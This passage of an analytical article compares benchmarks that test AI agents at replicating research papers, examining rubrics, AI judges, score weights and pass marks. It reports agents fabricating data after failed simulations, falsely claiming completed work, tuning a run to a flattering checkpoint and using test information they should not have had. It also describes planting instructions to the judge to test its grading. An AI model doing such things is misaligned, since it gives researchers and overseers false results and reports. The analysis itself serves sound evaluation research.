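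If the judgments were independent, 22 out of 25 would be consistent with a true preference rate between about 70% and 96%. But the judges may not have been entirely impartial. PaperCoder's program appeared in all three groups, so an attentive judge could have guessed which program the study was about. Seo, PaperCoder's lead developer, is also the first author of at least two of the 21 papers. If first authors did all the judging, Seo ranked PaperCoder's programs for those two.

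The model's ratings agreed fairly well with the authors' rankings, with a correlation of 0.78 when the model could compare a program with the authors' own code and 0.73 when it couldn't. Some of this agreement was easy to achieve, since a program written from an abstract is an obvious choice for last place. In the first version of the study, the model ranked this program last every time, and the authors gave it an average rank of 2.69 out of 3.

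Without the authors' code as a reference, the model also had trouble telling a good program from a very good one. On the 90 papers, it gave PaperCoder's programs an average of about 4.7 out of 5 and the authors' code 4.8. When the model could refer to the authors' code, PaperCoder's average fell to about 3.7. Scores also depended on which model did the grading. GPT-4o gave the authors' code for 19 of the papers in the author study an average of only 3.2.

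### What the authors said they valued

Seo and colleagues sorted the judges' reasons for choosing PaperCoder into six groups, and one judge could give several reasons. Completeness came up 16 times, clean structure 13, faithfulness to the paper eight, code quality seven, ease of use six and other strengths four. PaperBench's rubrics cover completeness and faithfulness, which account for 24 of the 54 reasons. Structure, quality and ease of use account for 26, and a replication rubric normally gives no credit for them. One judge liked the separate modules because they would make the system easy to maintain and extend. Another was glad that the code wasn't overloaded with comments.

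This suggests that authors care about qualities that rubrics leave out, but the evidence isn't strong. Judges spent an average of 45 minutes on ten programs, or four to five minutes each. That is long enough to see whether code is tidy but not to establish whether it is correct, so the reasons they gave may partly reflect what was quickest to notice. PaperCoder's programs were also almost four times as long as those written in a single request and were spread over more files. Judges who preferred them got both completeness and structure, so the study can't show which one decided the choice.

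The judges' verdicts also depended little on whether the code ran without repairs. Seo and colleagues ran PaperCoder's programs for the 90 papers as generated, and only four succeeded. Most of the failures came from missing or wrongly imported software, which a researcher can usually fix quickly. Such failures would count against a program much more in PaperBench's clean rerun, although a person replicating a paper might reasonably prefer a nearly working program to none.

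Other mistakes are harder to spot by reading. In the author study, the program for a paper on compressing text for retrieval ran after changes to five of its 1,132 lines. But its loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, was probably wrong, and its compression model failed to train as intended. Seo and colleagues blame the paper's oversimplified description.

In the first version of the study, authors listed about seven components per paper on average, whereas a PaperBench rubric averages 416 leaves. The example they had been shown may have influenced them, since it had four components for the method and two for evaluation, and they listed 3.5 and 2.0 on average. Even so, they apparently saw no need to list details as small as the number of bins in an encoder.

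By these lists, PaperCoder implemented 85% of the method, 70% of the evaluation and 48% of the data processing, or about 72% of all the components, with half credit for partial work. With the same model, it scored about 45% on PaperBench Code-Dev. The two tests used different papers and graders, and short lists with half credit are also easier to satisfy than hundreds of specific requirements.

An author who writes questions in advance has to decide which results matter and how closely an agent must match them. Anyone can then use those questions to test a new agent with little extra work, but the author can't foresee every reasonable alternative or every misleading shortcut. An author who reads finished work can recognize both, but her verdict applies only to the attempts she has read. Rankings are also limited because the best of ten programs may still be a poor replication.

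Neither study shows whether authors would disagree with a detailed rubric, because nobody had the same programs graded both by authors and against such a rubric. Researchers could test this directly by asking authors to rank attempts that a judge had already scored against a rubric. If authors often preferred the lower-scoring attempt, their reasons would help show what the rubric had missed. Such feedback is scarce, and Replica, a later benchmark, has it from only four authors.

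## Replica: rubrics written by a language model

PaperBench, ReplicationBench and Paper2Code all required work from people who had written the papers. Replica, which Falck and colleagues at the AI company Inherent released in August 2026, uses language models for most of that work. One model writes a rubric for each task and another grades the attempts. The benchmark has 310 tasks from 100 papers, and the team estimates that three large machine-learning conferences could supply another 36,000 tasks every year. Scale matters because the team built Replica to train an agent, which takes many more graded attempts than testing one.

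### One figure in one hour

In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure removed, along with that figure's caption. It has 60 minutes and one-seventh of an H200, a high-end graphics processor, to run experiments and recreate the figure. It can use the internet, but it may not download the original paper or use code derived from it. It submits the new figure, its code and a write-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro found and removed the figures, and the team checked every task by hand. The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers published between 1990 and 2026, and the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

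Many of the original experiments took much longer than an hour. When an experiment doesn't fit, the instructions call for the "most faithful scaled-down version", such as one with a smaller model or fewer training steps. An agent that shrinks an experiment unnecessarily loses credit. A faithful replication in Replica therefore has to fit into the hour and still test the paper's claim. The instructions prioritize the claim and the overall trend over matching individual numbers. An agent that sorted rewards into 64 bins instead of 32 would fail one leaf in PaperBench, but Replica's judge would probably ignore the difference.

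Scaling down an experiment takes judgment. If the agent shrinks it too far, the effect may disappear, and if the agent picks a very easy problem, every method may succeed and the comparison can't tell them apart. Every agent in the study scored lower on more recent papers. Falck and colleagues suggest this is because models have read less about these papers in training and because the papers' larger experiments are harder to scale down well.

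### A rubric written without the figure

Claude Opus 4.7 writes the rubric for each task, following a short general prompt and without seeing the removed figure. Falck and colleagues wanted the rubric to capture the paper's claims rather than details such as axis ranges, formatting and exact values. A model that could see the figure might require a curve to end at 0.83, and an honest one-hour version of a week-long experiment would then fail. This reason is sensible, but the team reports no comparison with rubrics written from the figure. Hiding the figure from the rubric writer is also only a partial safeguard, because the judge sees it when grading.

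The judge is GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It has ten minutes to examine the agent's files and the log of its work, and unlike PaperBench's judge it can rerun the code. It gives a score between 0 and 1 on each of five dimensions:

- how closely the new figure matches the original visually
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implements what the paper describes
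- whether the agent made good use of its computing time
- whether the agent acted with integrity, following the rules and not cheating.

The final score is the plain average of the five dimensions, so each has a weight of 20% in every task. Unlike PaperBench's engineers and authors, the model that writes the rubric can't set the weights. But it describes what would earn 0, 0.5 or 1 on a dimension, and those descriptions determine how much each mistake lowers the score.

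One of the published rubrics is for a figure in a 2000 statistics paper by Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani. They generated artificial data in which each example is ten random numbers, and its class depends on whether the sum of their squares exceeds a threshold. Their method adds up many tiny decision trees, each using only one of the ten numbers. The missing figure shows the effect the method learned for each number. Since all ten numbers matter equally and only their squares count, Claude inferred that the figure should contain ten almost identical U-shaped curves. The rubric gives full marks for this claim if the U-shapes are clear and half marks if they are faint. Line colours and panel arrangement don't matter.

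The same rubric contains a mathematical mistake. It gives only half marks for implementation to an agent that draws each curve by varying one number while holding the other nine at zero. The rubric prefers adding up the trees that use that number, but for this model the two methods give the same curve. Because each tree uses a single number, the model's output is a sum of ten separate functions:

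F(x₁, …, x₁₀) = f₁(x₁) + … + f₁₀(x₁₀)

Holding nine of the numbers at zero turns nine of these terms into constants, which moves the remaining curve up or down without changing its shape. An agent could therefore lose 10 of 100 points for using a correct method. An author of the paper would probably have noticed this mistake in the rubric. The team picked its three published rubrics at random, so similar mistakes may not be rare, but three rubrics are too few to estimate a rate.

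Another published rubric, for a 2002 paper on LSTMs (neural networks that process sequences), shows how the five dimensions overlap. The paper claims that adding "peephole" connections helps an LSTM learn precise timing. An agent that tests only the peephole version gets half marks for the visual match, because one of the expected curves is missing, and zero for implementation, because there is no comparison. It loses 30 points for this one omission before the judge considers whether the results support the claim.

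An agent can also get full marks for supporting the claim even when its results don't support it. Under the LSTM rubric, results that diverge because of scaling down can still earn a 1 if the figure shows the comparison and the agent states the problem clearly. This gives the agent less reason to fake a success, but it also means a high score isn't good evidence that the original finding holds. Falck and colleagues chose well-known papers partly because human raters would find them easier to assess, and they think this has mostly kept out results that don't replicate. They acknowledge that a much larger collection would need judges that can recognize such results.

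None of the three published rubrics has a section on integrity, so the judge presumably gets its integrity criteria from general instructions. The system prompt for the team's trained agent warns that fabricated results will score 0, but a zero for integrity alone removes only 20 points. A fabricated experiment should also lose marks for implementation, but only a rule that sets the whole score to zero for fabrication would guarantee a 0.

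### Agreement with people

To check the judge, Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings from 20 people who had a PhD or were studying for one. The first of two studies used 76 of them, from 19 people. For each ranking, a person ordered six attempts at the same figure without knowing which agent had made them. The team compared these rankings with those of two automated judges, both using GPT-5.5 in Codex. One graded with the task's rubric, and the other, the plain judge, followed the same general instructions for every task.

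The team measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings one pair at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and −1 means one ranking reverses the other. Six attempts form 15 pairs. The last column of the table converts each τ into the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, assuming no ties.

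| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two runs of the plain judge | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two humans | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and humans | 0.19 | 60% |
| Plain judge and humans | 0.15 | 58% |

The rubric judge agreed with people on about three pairs in five, where random guessing would have agreed on half. It agreed with them on about two more pairs in a hundred than the plain judge did. When the two judges clearly disagreed about a pair, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time. If people had no real preference between the judges, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the study doesn't establish that the rubric helped, although Falck and colleagues head this part of their paper "Rubric judge reliably captures human taste".

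These figures are hard to generalize because of how the team chose the tasks. It started with tasks on which both judges gave the attempts widely spread scores, then picked the ten where the judges disagreed most. This is an efficient way to compare two judges, since a task on which they agree can't show which is closer to people. But when the judges put a pair of attempts in opposite orders, a person can agree with only one of them, so choosing tasks with many such pairs lowers the judges' average agreement with people. On ordinary tasks, both might do better than 0.19 and 0.15. The wide spread of scores probably raised the 0.66, because a judge can repeat its own ranking more easily when the attempts differ a lot. All ten tasks also came from the machine-learning papers used for training, so the team didn't test the judge on the science papers.

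The study provides much better evidence that the judge is consistent than that it is valid, meaning that its rankings reflect how good the replications are. A judge that preferred longer write-ups could give the same attempts the same ranking every time and still have little validity. Human rankings are an imperfect test of validity because people disagreed with each other, but the rubric judge agreed with people less than they agreed among themselves.

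The consistency figure appears to come from grading twice with the same rubric, so it doesn't show how much the ranking would change if Claude wrote the rubric again or another model wrote it. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) had language models design and apply their own evaluation criteria, and found that the models were consistent with themselves but differed from one another. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), concludes from this work that it is a mistake to generate a rubric once and apply it with every model. Replica uses an Anthropic model to write its rubrics and an OpenAI model to apply them.

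### An agent trained on the judge

Consistency is especially valuable for training. Falck and colleagues trained an agent with reinforcement learning. The agent tried each task eight times, and training made the choices behind its higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the scores differ only by chance, the agent learns nothing useful. Averaging three runs of the rubric judge reduced this noise as much as averaging eight runs of the plain judge. However, the agent will also learn any consistent preference of the judge.

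The training produced Faraday, a version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Faraday plans the experiments and interprets the results but leaves the programming to Codex with GPT-5.5, a far larger model. According to the rubric judge, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. Its average score on the test tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

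The same judge, GPT-5.5, scored Faraday in training and on the test tasks. The test results show that Faraday's skills carry over to papers it hasn't trained on, but they can't show whether it learned to do better science or to produce work that this judge scores highly. GPT-5.5 also writes code for Faraday and is one of the systems it is compared with, so any bias toward its own style of code could affect the comparison.

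The team tested whether Faraday led only because it had learned what the judge rewards. Over 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the instructions for GPT-5.5 using the judge's feedback on earlier attempts. The final instructions warned against many of the mistakes the judge had penalized, but they barely raised the score. Written advice was therefore not enough to close the gap, though Faraday could still have learned habits that the judge rewards and that are hard to put into words.

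The scores on separate dimensions complicate the team's description of Faraday as a more rigorous scientist. On the training tasks, Faraday scored higher than Claude on visual match, support for the claim and use of computing time, but about the same on faithful implementation and integrity, the two dimensions closest to what most people mean by rigour.

Another experiment used the judge on 20 variants of existing tasks, made by Claude Opus 4.8. In ten of them, Opus changed the paper's claim, usually to the opposite. For example, the original paper on Adam, a widely used training algorithm, found that training can become unstable without a certain correction step, but the altered version says the step is unnecessary. The judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 variants, which Falck and colleagues present as weak evidence that Faraday can innovate. But an experiment done honestly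 should often contradict a reversed claim, so it is unclear what a high score means on the ten tasks with changed claims. The team cautions that it never checked the judge against people's judgments on such variants.

The second human study provided some independent evidence. Eleven people ranked sets of three attempts, one each by Faraday, Claude and GPT-5.5, again without knowing which was which. They placed Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings (71%), compared with about 14 expected by chance. However, the team used only sets in which the rubric judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 higher than both rivals. The result therefore shows that people usually agree with the judge when it scores Faraday much higher, but, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that people prefer Faraday in general.

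Some attempts do show better scientific practice. One task required an LSTM to learn to produce a regular rhythm, and training failed at first for both Faraday and GPT-5.5. Faraday's coding assistant began to set the network's connections by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. GPT-5.5 pushed its network towards the expected behaviour with special starting values and extra training signals, then chose a point in training when the result looked right. Both approaches could produce a convincing figure, but only Faraday's tested whether the network could learn the rhythm. The team found this example by looking at the tasks with the largest gaps in Faraday's favour, so it isn't typical.

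### Comments from four authors

Falck and colleagues also asked authors from four of the original papers to comment on Faraday's replication of one figure from their paper. These authors didn't help write the rubrics, and their comments didn't affect any scores.

They liked much of Faraday's work. One praised a "nice and clever toy task design", and another wrote that the agent's code "more closely follows equation (1) in the paper", presumably compared with the code behind the original result. If so, Faraday followed the text where the authors' own code had departed from it.

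Their criticisms included convoluted code, a poor section of a write-up and a test problem that was "probably too easy". The last matters most for Replica's definition of replication, because a scaled-down experiment is faithful only if it is still hard enough to test the claim. Someone who has worked on the problem is well placed to judge that, but Claude has to anticipate that judgment from the paper when it writes the rubric.

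### Can models write rubrics now?

In 2025, Starace and colleagues found no model that could reliably write a PaperBench rubric from start to finish. Replica doesn't directly overturn that finding, because its rubrics are much simpler. For each one, Claude writes a page or two about a single figure, with fixed headings and weights, rather than hundreds of leaves for a whole paper. Replica's judge has to fill in much of the detail.

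Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, had two models use four methods to write rubrics for replicating papers, and simplified the rubrics into checklists. They compared these with reference rubrics in meaning and in the scores each rubric produced. With the best method, agreement in scores came close to the human baseline. Similarity in meaning improved less, so a model's rubric can produce similar scores while listing somewhat different requirements.

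The model-written rubrics also tended to score too high, split requirements too finely and adapt poorly to different fields. The bias towards high scores would matter most when scores are compared with a fixed threshold. Models have clearly improved at writing rubrics since 2025. Experts could now save much of the labour that PaperBench needed by correcting a model's draft, if they find the drafts less tedious to check than Starace and colleagues did.

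### Grading a manuscript

A benchmark can also do without a rubric for each paper. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) turned eight award-winning papers from ICML 2025 into short specifications that list the hypotheses, experimental design, measures and main findings. Six automated research systems received these specifications, each in a format it accepts, and tried to produce a complete scientific manuscript from each one. Two of the eight are position papers, which argue for a view, so it isn't obvious what replicating them would involve.

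The team aimed for a coherent and plausible piece of research and did not require an exact reconstruction of the original. It left most of the assessment to reviewers. The systems produced 45 manuscripts, of which eight were too short to review. Three AI reviewers assessed the other 37, and ten were accepted. Three people then reviewed each of the ten, giving marks from 1 to 4 for technical quality, clarity, significance, originality, formatting and relevance of citations. They also gave an overall recommendation on a six-point scale. No formula connects the six marks to the recommendation, so each reviewer decided how much weight to give each quality.

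None of the six marks measures whether the manuscript agrees with the original paper, and a manuscript may earn a higher mark for originality by departing from it. The team compared the wording of each manuscript with its source, but similarity in wording had little relation to the reviewers' ratings. MLReplicate therefore measures whether a system can write an acceptable paper on a given topic more than whether it can replicate one.

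The reviewers saw manuscripts, and Gaddipati and colleagues didn't check the experiments behind them, which they acknowledge as a limitation. One system, CycleResearcher, can't run experiments. Yet human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their reviews of its papers, the lowest rate among the four systems they reviewed. The rate across all systems was 59%. The systems ran on older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so their poor results are weak evidence about current agents.

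### Counting claims in the code

*SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), released in August, instead grades only the code. It divides 30 machine-learning papers into 1,491 claims about how to implement the work. Each claim concerns numerical settings, methods, experimental procedures or the order of steps. The team derived these four categories from a judge's explanations for 312 failed leaves in PaperBench attempts. A program is faithful if it implements what the paper specifies, whatever results it would produce.

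Language models extracted the claims, and people spent one to two hours per paper checking them. The reviewers were probably members of the SA-Bench team, not the papers' authors. They rejected about 17% of the claims and changed many more. Some rejected claims described methods from earlier papers, and others were reported results written as instructions. The models also missed details that appeared only in appendices. In one case, they extracted a sampling procedure but left out the rule for how many steps to run.

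GPT-5.5 scores each claim 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A program gets 0.75 for a minor deviation and 0.25 if it replaces the paper's central mechanism with a different one. People who checked 200 scores agreed with about 87% of them. But simple rules give 30–40% of claims a zero before the model grades them, for example when a search for the claim's keywords finds nothing. A correct program that uses different names could get a zero this way.

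According to the formula that Hu and colleagues give, a paper's score is the plain average over its claims. The number of claims would then set the weights: 35% for numerical settings, 34% for methods, 20% for procedures and 11% for the order of steps. The published scores don't fit this formula. For all 12 combinations of model and agent program, the overall score equals the plain average of the scores for the four kinds of claim, apart from rounding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with PaperCoder, the best combination, scored 0.470 on numerical settings, 0.299 on methods, 0.209 on procedures and 0.226 on order:

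(0.470 + 0.299 + 0.209 + 0.226) / 4 = 0.301

This exactly matches the reported total, so each kind of claim seems to have carried 25% of the weight. A claim about order would then count roughly three times as much as one about a numerical setting. Weighting each kind by its number of claims would raise the best score to roughly 0.33.

With either calculation, the weights depend on how the text is divided into claims. For one paper, the models extracted three claims about a single component that sends different kinds of data through different parts of a network. A reviewer merged them because a programmer would write all three parts together. The merge was reasonable as a wording decision, but it cut the component's weight to about a third of what it had been. In PaperBench, merging three sibling leaves would not change the weight of the requirement above them.

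## PaperBenchX: rerun evidence and a pass mark

Replica and SA-Bench save labour by having language models draft the requirements. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) returns to human experts for this work and adds a stricter definition of success. The benchmark, which the company UniPat AI released in October 2026, reports a weighted average like PaperBench's, but it also counts the tasks on which an agent scores above 90%. The best agent averaged 59% and scored above 90% on 13 of 93 tasks.

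### One claim per task

A PaperBenchX task covers a single claim, usually tied to a figure or table, whereas in PaperBench an agent rebuilds as much of a paper as it can. The agent gets the paper, the field's specialist software, and a specification of what to simulate and what evidence to submit. Time limits range from 4 to 72 hours, with a median of 7. Wu and colleagues call the task reproduction, but it is replication because the agent has to build the experiment from the paper's text.

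One of the team's 12 public tasks concerns a stack of six thin transparent layers with slots cut through it. Such a stack traps light at certain wavelengths, where its reflection changes sharply. The agent has to simulate the stack in Meep, an open-source program for modelling light, without slots and then with each of four slot widths from 0.03 to 0.15 micrometres. It then has to locate these resonances and show that the result holds in a finer simulation. If it can't identify a resonance, it must leave that resonance unresolved rather than use the paper's value.

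The benchmark covers 12 research areas, mostly outside machine learning. It has 3,168 criteria, with a median of 38 per task, far fewer than in a typical PaperBench rubric. According to the team's inventory, 70 of the 93 tasks concern devices for radio waves or light, while eight are in computational chemistry and four in materials science. A model that is good at simulating electromagnetic fields therefore has a large advantage.

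### Nine steps without the papers' authors

The papers' authors have no role in PaperBenchX. Other experts in each field build the tasks in nine steps:

1. An expert picks a paper with a claim that an agent could test with the available software and computing power.
2. The expert sets the scope: the conditions to simulate, the evidence needed, and any alternative methods that count as valid.
3. The expert sets up the software.
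4. The expert writes the public specification without giving away the rubric.
5. The expert builds a private version of the experiment and runs it, to confirm that it can finish within the limits.
6. The expert turns the evidence requirements into leaves, each with a scoring rule, a tolerance and a weight.
7. The team reruns the private version on a clean copy of the software, exactly as it will later rerun agents' work.
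8. The team scores trial workflows, some successful, some partly successful and some invalid, to see whether the rubric treats them correctly.
9. Two independent experts review the scope, fairness and scoring.

If a task fails because of its scope, its software or the expert's workflow, the team rebuilds it from the start. If the problem is in the rubric or the grading program, the team returns to step 6. The whole process took more than 1,000 hours, or about 11 hours per task.

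In the private version, someone other than the paper's authors has run the experiment and produced evidence for the claim, which is a check that PaperBench lacks. This rerun would have a good chance of exposing a bug behind a published number. Experts would also presumably have dropped any claim they couldn't reproduce, so the 93 claims are probably more replicable than most.

Like the agent, an outside expert has to guess what the paper leaves out. The list of valid alternatives in step 2 should reduce the harm, since an agent that makes a different reasonable choice can still get credit. The expert also sets the weights, but Wu and colleagues give no rule for choosing them and don't report how often the two reviewers changed one.

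The trial workflows in step 8 test the grading itself, which other benchmark designers often neglect to do. The team corrupts one input or figure and checks that only the leaves depending on it lose credit. It also copies the output for one design and labels it as another, which the grading program should reject. Finally, it plants instructions to the judge in reports and log files to check that they can't change a score.

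### What counts as evidence

Grading starts with a clean rerun, as in PaperBench, but with the internet disconnected. Only files that the rerun generates can earn credit, and they must show where a result came from. If an agent reports that a simulation converged, meaning that further refinement would barely change the answer, the rerun must have produced a convergence record. A reported quantity needs both the simulator's raw output and the analysis used to derive it from that output. A script that prints invented numbers can earn credit for results in PaperBench, but in PaperBenchX it would also have to fake the simulator's logs.

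The judge can use the agent's own report to decide where to look, but not as a substitute for missing evidence. This rule is sensible because agents often wrongly claim success. In the Apodex Team's *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a test of 97 scientific workflows, 75.5% of the failed attempts by agents running in Claude Code ended with a claim that the work was complete.

Simple programs check what they can test directly, such as units, file formats and whether a number is within its tolerance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judges the criteria that need knowledge of the field. It is also one of the ten models being ranked, and another OpenAI model leads the ranking by less than a point. The fixed checks limit how much the judge could favour either model, but Wu and colleagues do not report how many criteria the judge decides or how often it agrees with people.

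### Three stages and their weights

Every leaf belongs to one of three stages. Modeling covers whether the agent set up the right system, such as whether the simulated stack has six layers and slots that go all the way through. Execution covers whether the simulations ran and left genuine logs and data. Validation covers how the agent analyzed those data and whether the numbers support the claim.

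Wu and colleagues don't state how the weight is divided among the stages, but their scores allow the same kind of estimate as for PaperBench. Let m, e and v be the shares of Modeling, Execution and Validation, which add up to 1. The averages over all ten contestants then give

62.73m + 61.83e + 42.91v = 49.26

The scores for Modeling and Execution are so close that the split of weight between them hardly affects the estimate of Validation's share. That share is 66% if all the remaining weight is on Execution and 68% if it is all on Modeling. The same calculation for individual contestants gives anything from 54% to 78%, partly because the shares can differ between tasks. Missing submissions, which count as zero in the overall average, may also be left out of the stage scores, and that would make the estimates too high.

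Validation therefore seems to carry about two-thirds of the weight, though the margin of error is wide. In PaperBench, code that merely looked correct carried half the weight or more. Readers can calculate the exact shares for the 12 public tasks, but the team is keeping the other 81 hidden so that future models can't train on them.

### Scores under both measures

The table shows the results for the ten contestants. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex, and the others ran in Claude Code.

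| | Average score | Tasks above 90% | Modeling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.08% | 13 | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.17% | 12 | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.96% | 11 | 72.1% | 69.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.07% | 9 | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.52% | 7 | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.24% | 7 | 62.4% | 60.7% | 42.3% |
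| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.76% | 5 | 64.4% | 61.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45.47% | 7 | 59.9% | 57.5% | 41.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.78% | 7 | 51.1% | 51.9% | 37.1% |
| HY3 | 27.53% | 2 | 36.8% | 40.6% | 19.7% |

The scores for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 partly reflect Opus 5's work, which the team used for the 11 tasks that Fable 5.1 refused and the 13 that Fable 5 refused.

Of the 930 attempts, 80 passed the 90% mark. Those passes came from 22 tasks, and no model passed any of the other 71. The number of passes is a coarse way to compare models. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 both passed seven tasks, although their average scores differ by 12 points, and only one task separates first place from second and second from third.

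Validation is the main obstacle to passing. If it carries two-thirds of the weight, an agent with perfect scores for Modeling and Execution still needs more than 85% on Validation. In 304 attempts, the agent scored at least 80% on both earlier stages, but its Validation score averaged 58%, and only 53 of these attempts passed.

### Simulating the wrong thing

A task about eight small antennas in a phone shows how an agent can run an experiment properly and still fail. The antennas have to work at the same time without interfering with one another. GPT-6 Astra built two versions in HFSS, a commercial simulator, and both simulations converged. Some of its figures for isolation and gain were right. But it listed one critical length as a parameter and never used it in the model, so HFSS accurately simulated the wrong design. As a result, the amount of power reflected at the target frequency,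 which was central to the paper's claim, was wrong. The attempt scored 43.5%. Opus 5 took more than twice as many steps and scored 41.3%.

Another task concerns a coupler that passes light of any polarization into a chip. GPT-6 Astra got full marks for Execution and 41.9% for Validation. In one of its simulations, less than 5% of the light with one polarization got through. Kimi K3 had the best Modeling score on this task, 83.6%, but one of its main calculations returned an error value instead of a number. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents check one simple case before running all 39 variants.

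The journalist Huang Xiaoyi (2026), in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！*, describes how DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash corrected a mistake too late. It changed the direction of an antenna's input after its last complete test and submitted without rerunning the whole workflow. It had also left out a square in a formula. It finished all three required simulations but scored zero for Validation and 13.2% overall.

Some attempts failed because they left no evidence the team could trust. Agents submitted saved results in a way that prevented a proper rerun, used information about the test that they shouldn't have had, or stopped before producing anything to grade. These failures need different remedies from an error such as a wrong antenna length, which is a good reason to publish the stage scores.

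Taking more steps did not reliably raise scores. Fable 5.1 averaged 113 steps per task and GPT-6 Astra averaged 349, but they scored almost the same. Wu and colleagues think careful preparation matters more, and note that Fable 5 spent 37% of its time understanding the paper and writing code, the most of the four models they examined. Four models are too few to establish this, but the explanation fits the antenna case, where more simulation could not have fixed the model.

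### The same gap in physics

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) had found a similar gap in March with 30 physics papers. More than 20 research groups at Peking University contributed the tasks. Experts replicated every paper, and another expert checked each result. The output of the experts' programs serves as the reference, and a grader can compare the agent's output with it number by number.

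A grading agent scores each attempt on four dimensions, and the weights are the same for every paper:

score = 0.05 × methodology + 0.30 × code + 0.60 × data + 0.05 × completeness

Methodology covers whether the agent identified the right equations and algorithms, and completeness covers whether it submitted everything required. Data carries most of the weight and covers how closely the agent's numbers match the reference. The experts set tolerances for each task, with looser ones for simulations that involve chance.

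The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall, with 78% for methodology, 43% for code, 21% for data and 92% for completeness. Methodology and completeness carry only a tenth of the weight, but they contributed a quarter of its overall score and 40% of DeepSeek V3.2's 18.5%. An agent could score 40% overall, higher than any agent in the study, without producing a single accurate number, even though the weights heavily favour data.

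Qiu and colleagues count an attempt as an end-to-end success only if it scores above 90% on every dimension. None of the six agents succeeded on any paper. With 30 papers, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. The models are now several generations old, and PaperBenchX's results suggest that newer ones would do better, though probably not well.

Many of the failures resemble the misbuilt antenna. In a nuclear physics task, an agent replaced the required equations with a simpler version. It got the overall binding energies and sizes of the nuclei about right, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV, when the tolerance was 0.5 MeV. In another task, the original paper used the letter k for the tension of the "string" that binds quarks together, and the agent mistook it for κ, a different quantity used in modern software. Programs with such errors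 usually run without an error message to warn the agent.

Some agents tested on PRBench made up their data. When the simulation failed in one task, the agent drew the required curves from formulas with decay rates it had typed in. The files had the right format, but some values were wrong by orders of magnitude. The agent's instructions had forbidden making up data, and Qiu and colleagues suspect that agents gradually lose track of such rules during long tasks. The paper doesn't describe a clean rerun, so the benchmark depends on the grading agent to notice invented data.

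### Why an average and a pass mark disagree

As an agent meets more criteria, its average score rises steadily, but its pass rate can stay near zero before climbing steeply. Suppose a task has 38 equally weighted criteria, the median number in PaperBenchX, and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one. To pass, it must score above 90%, so it can miss at most three. If its chance on each criterion is 80%, it averages 80% but passes only 4% of the time. At 90% it passes 46% of the time, and at 95% it passes 88% of the time.

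In this simple model, an agent that averages 60% would pass about once in 100,000 attempts. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% but passed 14% of its tasks, so its real chances must be much more uneven than the model assumes. Some tasks are far easier than others. The ten contestants together averaged 84% in materials science and 34% on radio filters and related surfaces. Criteria also tend to fail together, since one wrong length can make every quantity that depends on it wrong.

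Failed attempts can therefore still contain useful work, even when the pass rate is low. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests covering several kinds of research work, attempts that scored zero under pass-or-fail scoring still passed 52% to 66% of the individual checks on average. A researcher who plans to finish the job herself could build on such attempts, but someone who wants to rely on the result without checking it needs to know the pass rate.

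The choice of 90% therefore matters, but Wu and colleagues don't defend it or report results for any other mark. Those results can't be worked out from the averages either. With the same average and number of passes, GPT-6 Astra could in principle have scored at least 80% on anywhere from 13 to 67 tasks. The highest reported scores on the phone antenna and the coupler were 43.5% and 73.1%, so a somewhat lower mark would not have changed those outcomes.

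*EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary digital work, does compare pass marks, from 75% to 95%. The ranking of its 19 agents becomes noticeably less stable only at 95%, where 7% of attempts pass and two agents pass nothing. If PaperBenchX behaves the same way, a somewhat lower pass mark would largely preserve its ranking, even if it changed the headline result of 13 tasks out of 93.

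A pass mark can also be too strict to be informative. *FrontierChallenge* requires 99.9%, and its best agents passed 20 of 97 tasks. On its six tasks in electrochemistry and environmental science, the highest average was 94.9%, but no agent passed any of them. An agent with that average and no passes must have scored above 90% on at least three of the six, which would have been passes under PaperBenchX's rule.

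Whether an attempt passes also depends on whether the mark applies to the total or to each part. If the earlier estimate of the weights is right, an attempt that scores 100% on Modeling and Execution and 86% on Validation would just pass in PaperBenchX, but it would fail under a rule like PRBench's, which requires more than 90% on every part. *EverydayBench* uses both kinds of mark, requiring 85% overall and at least 3 out of 5 on every component.

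An attempt can pass under PaperBenchX's or PRBench's rule without reproducing the paper's main finding, as long as the criteria for that finding carry little enough weight. Because each PaperBenchX task has only one claim, Wu and colleagues could prevent this by making support for the claim a requirement for passing.

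## CORE-Bench and ReplicatorBench: answer keys other than the paper

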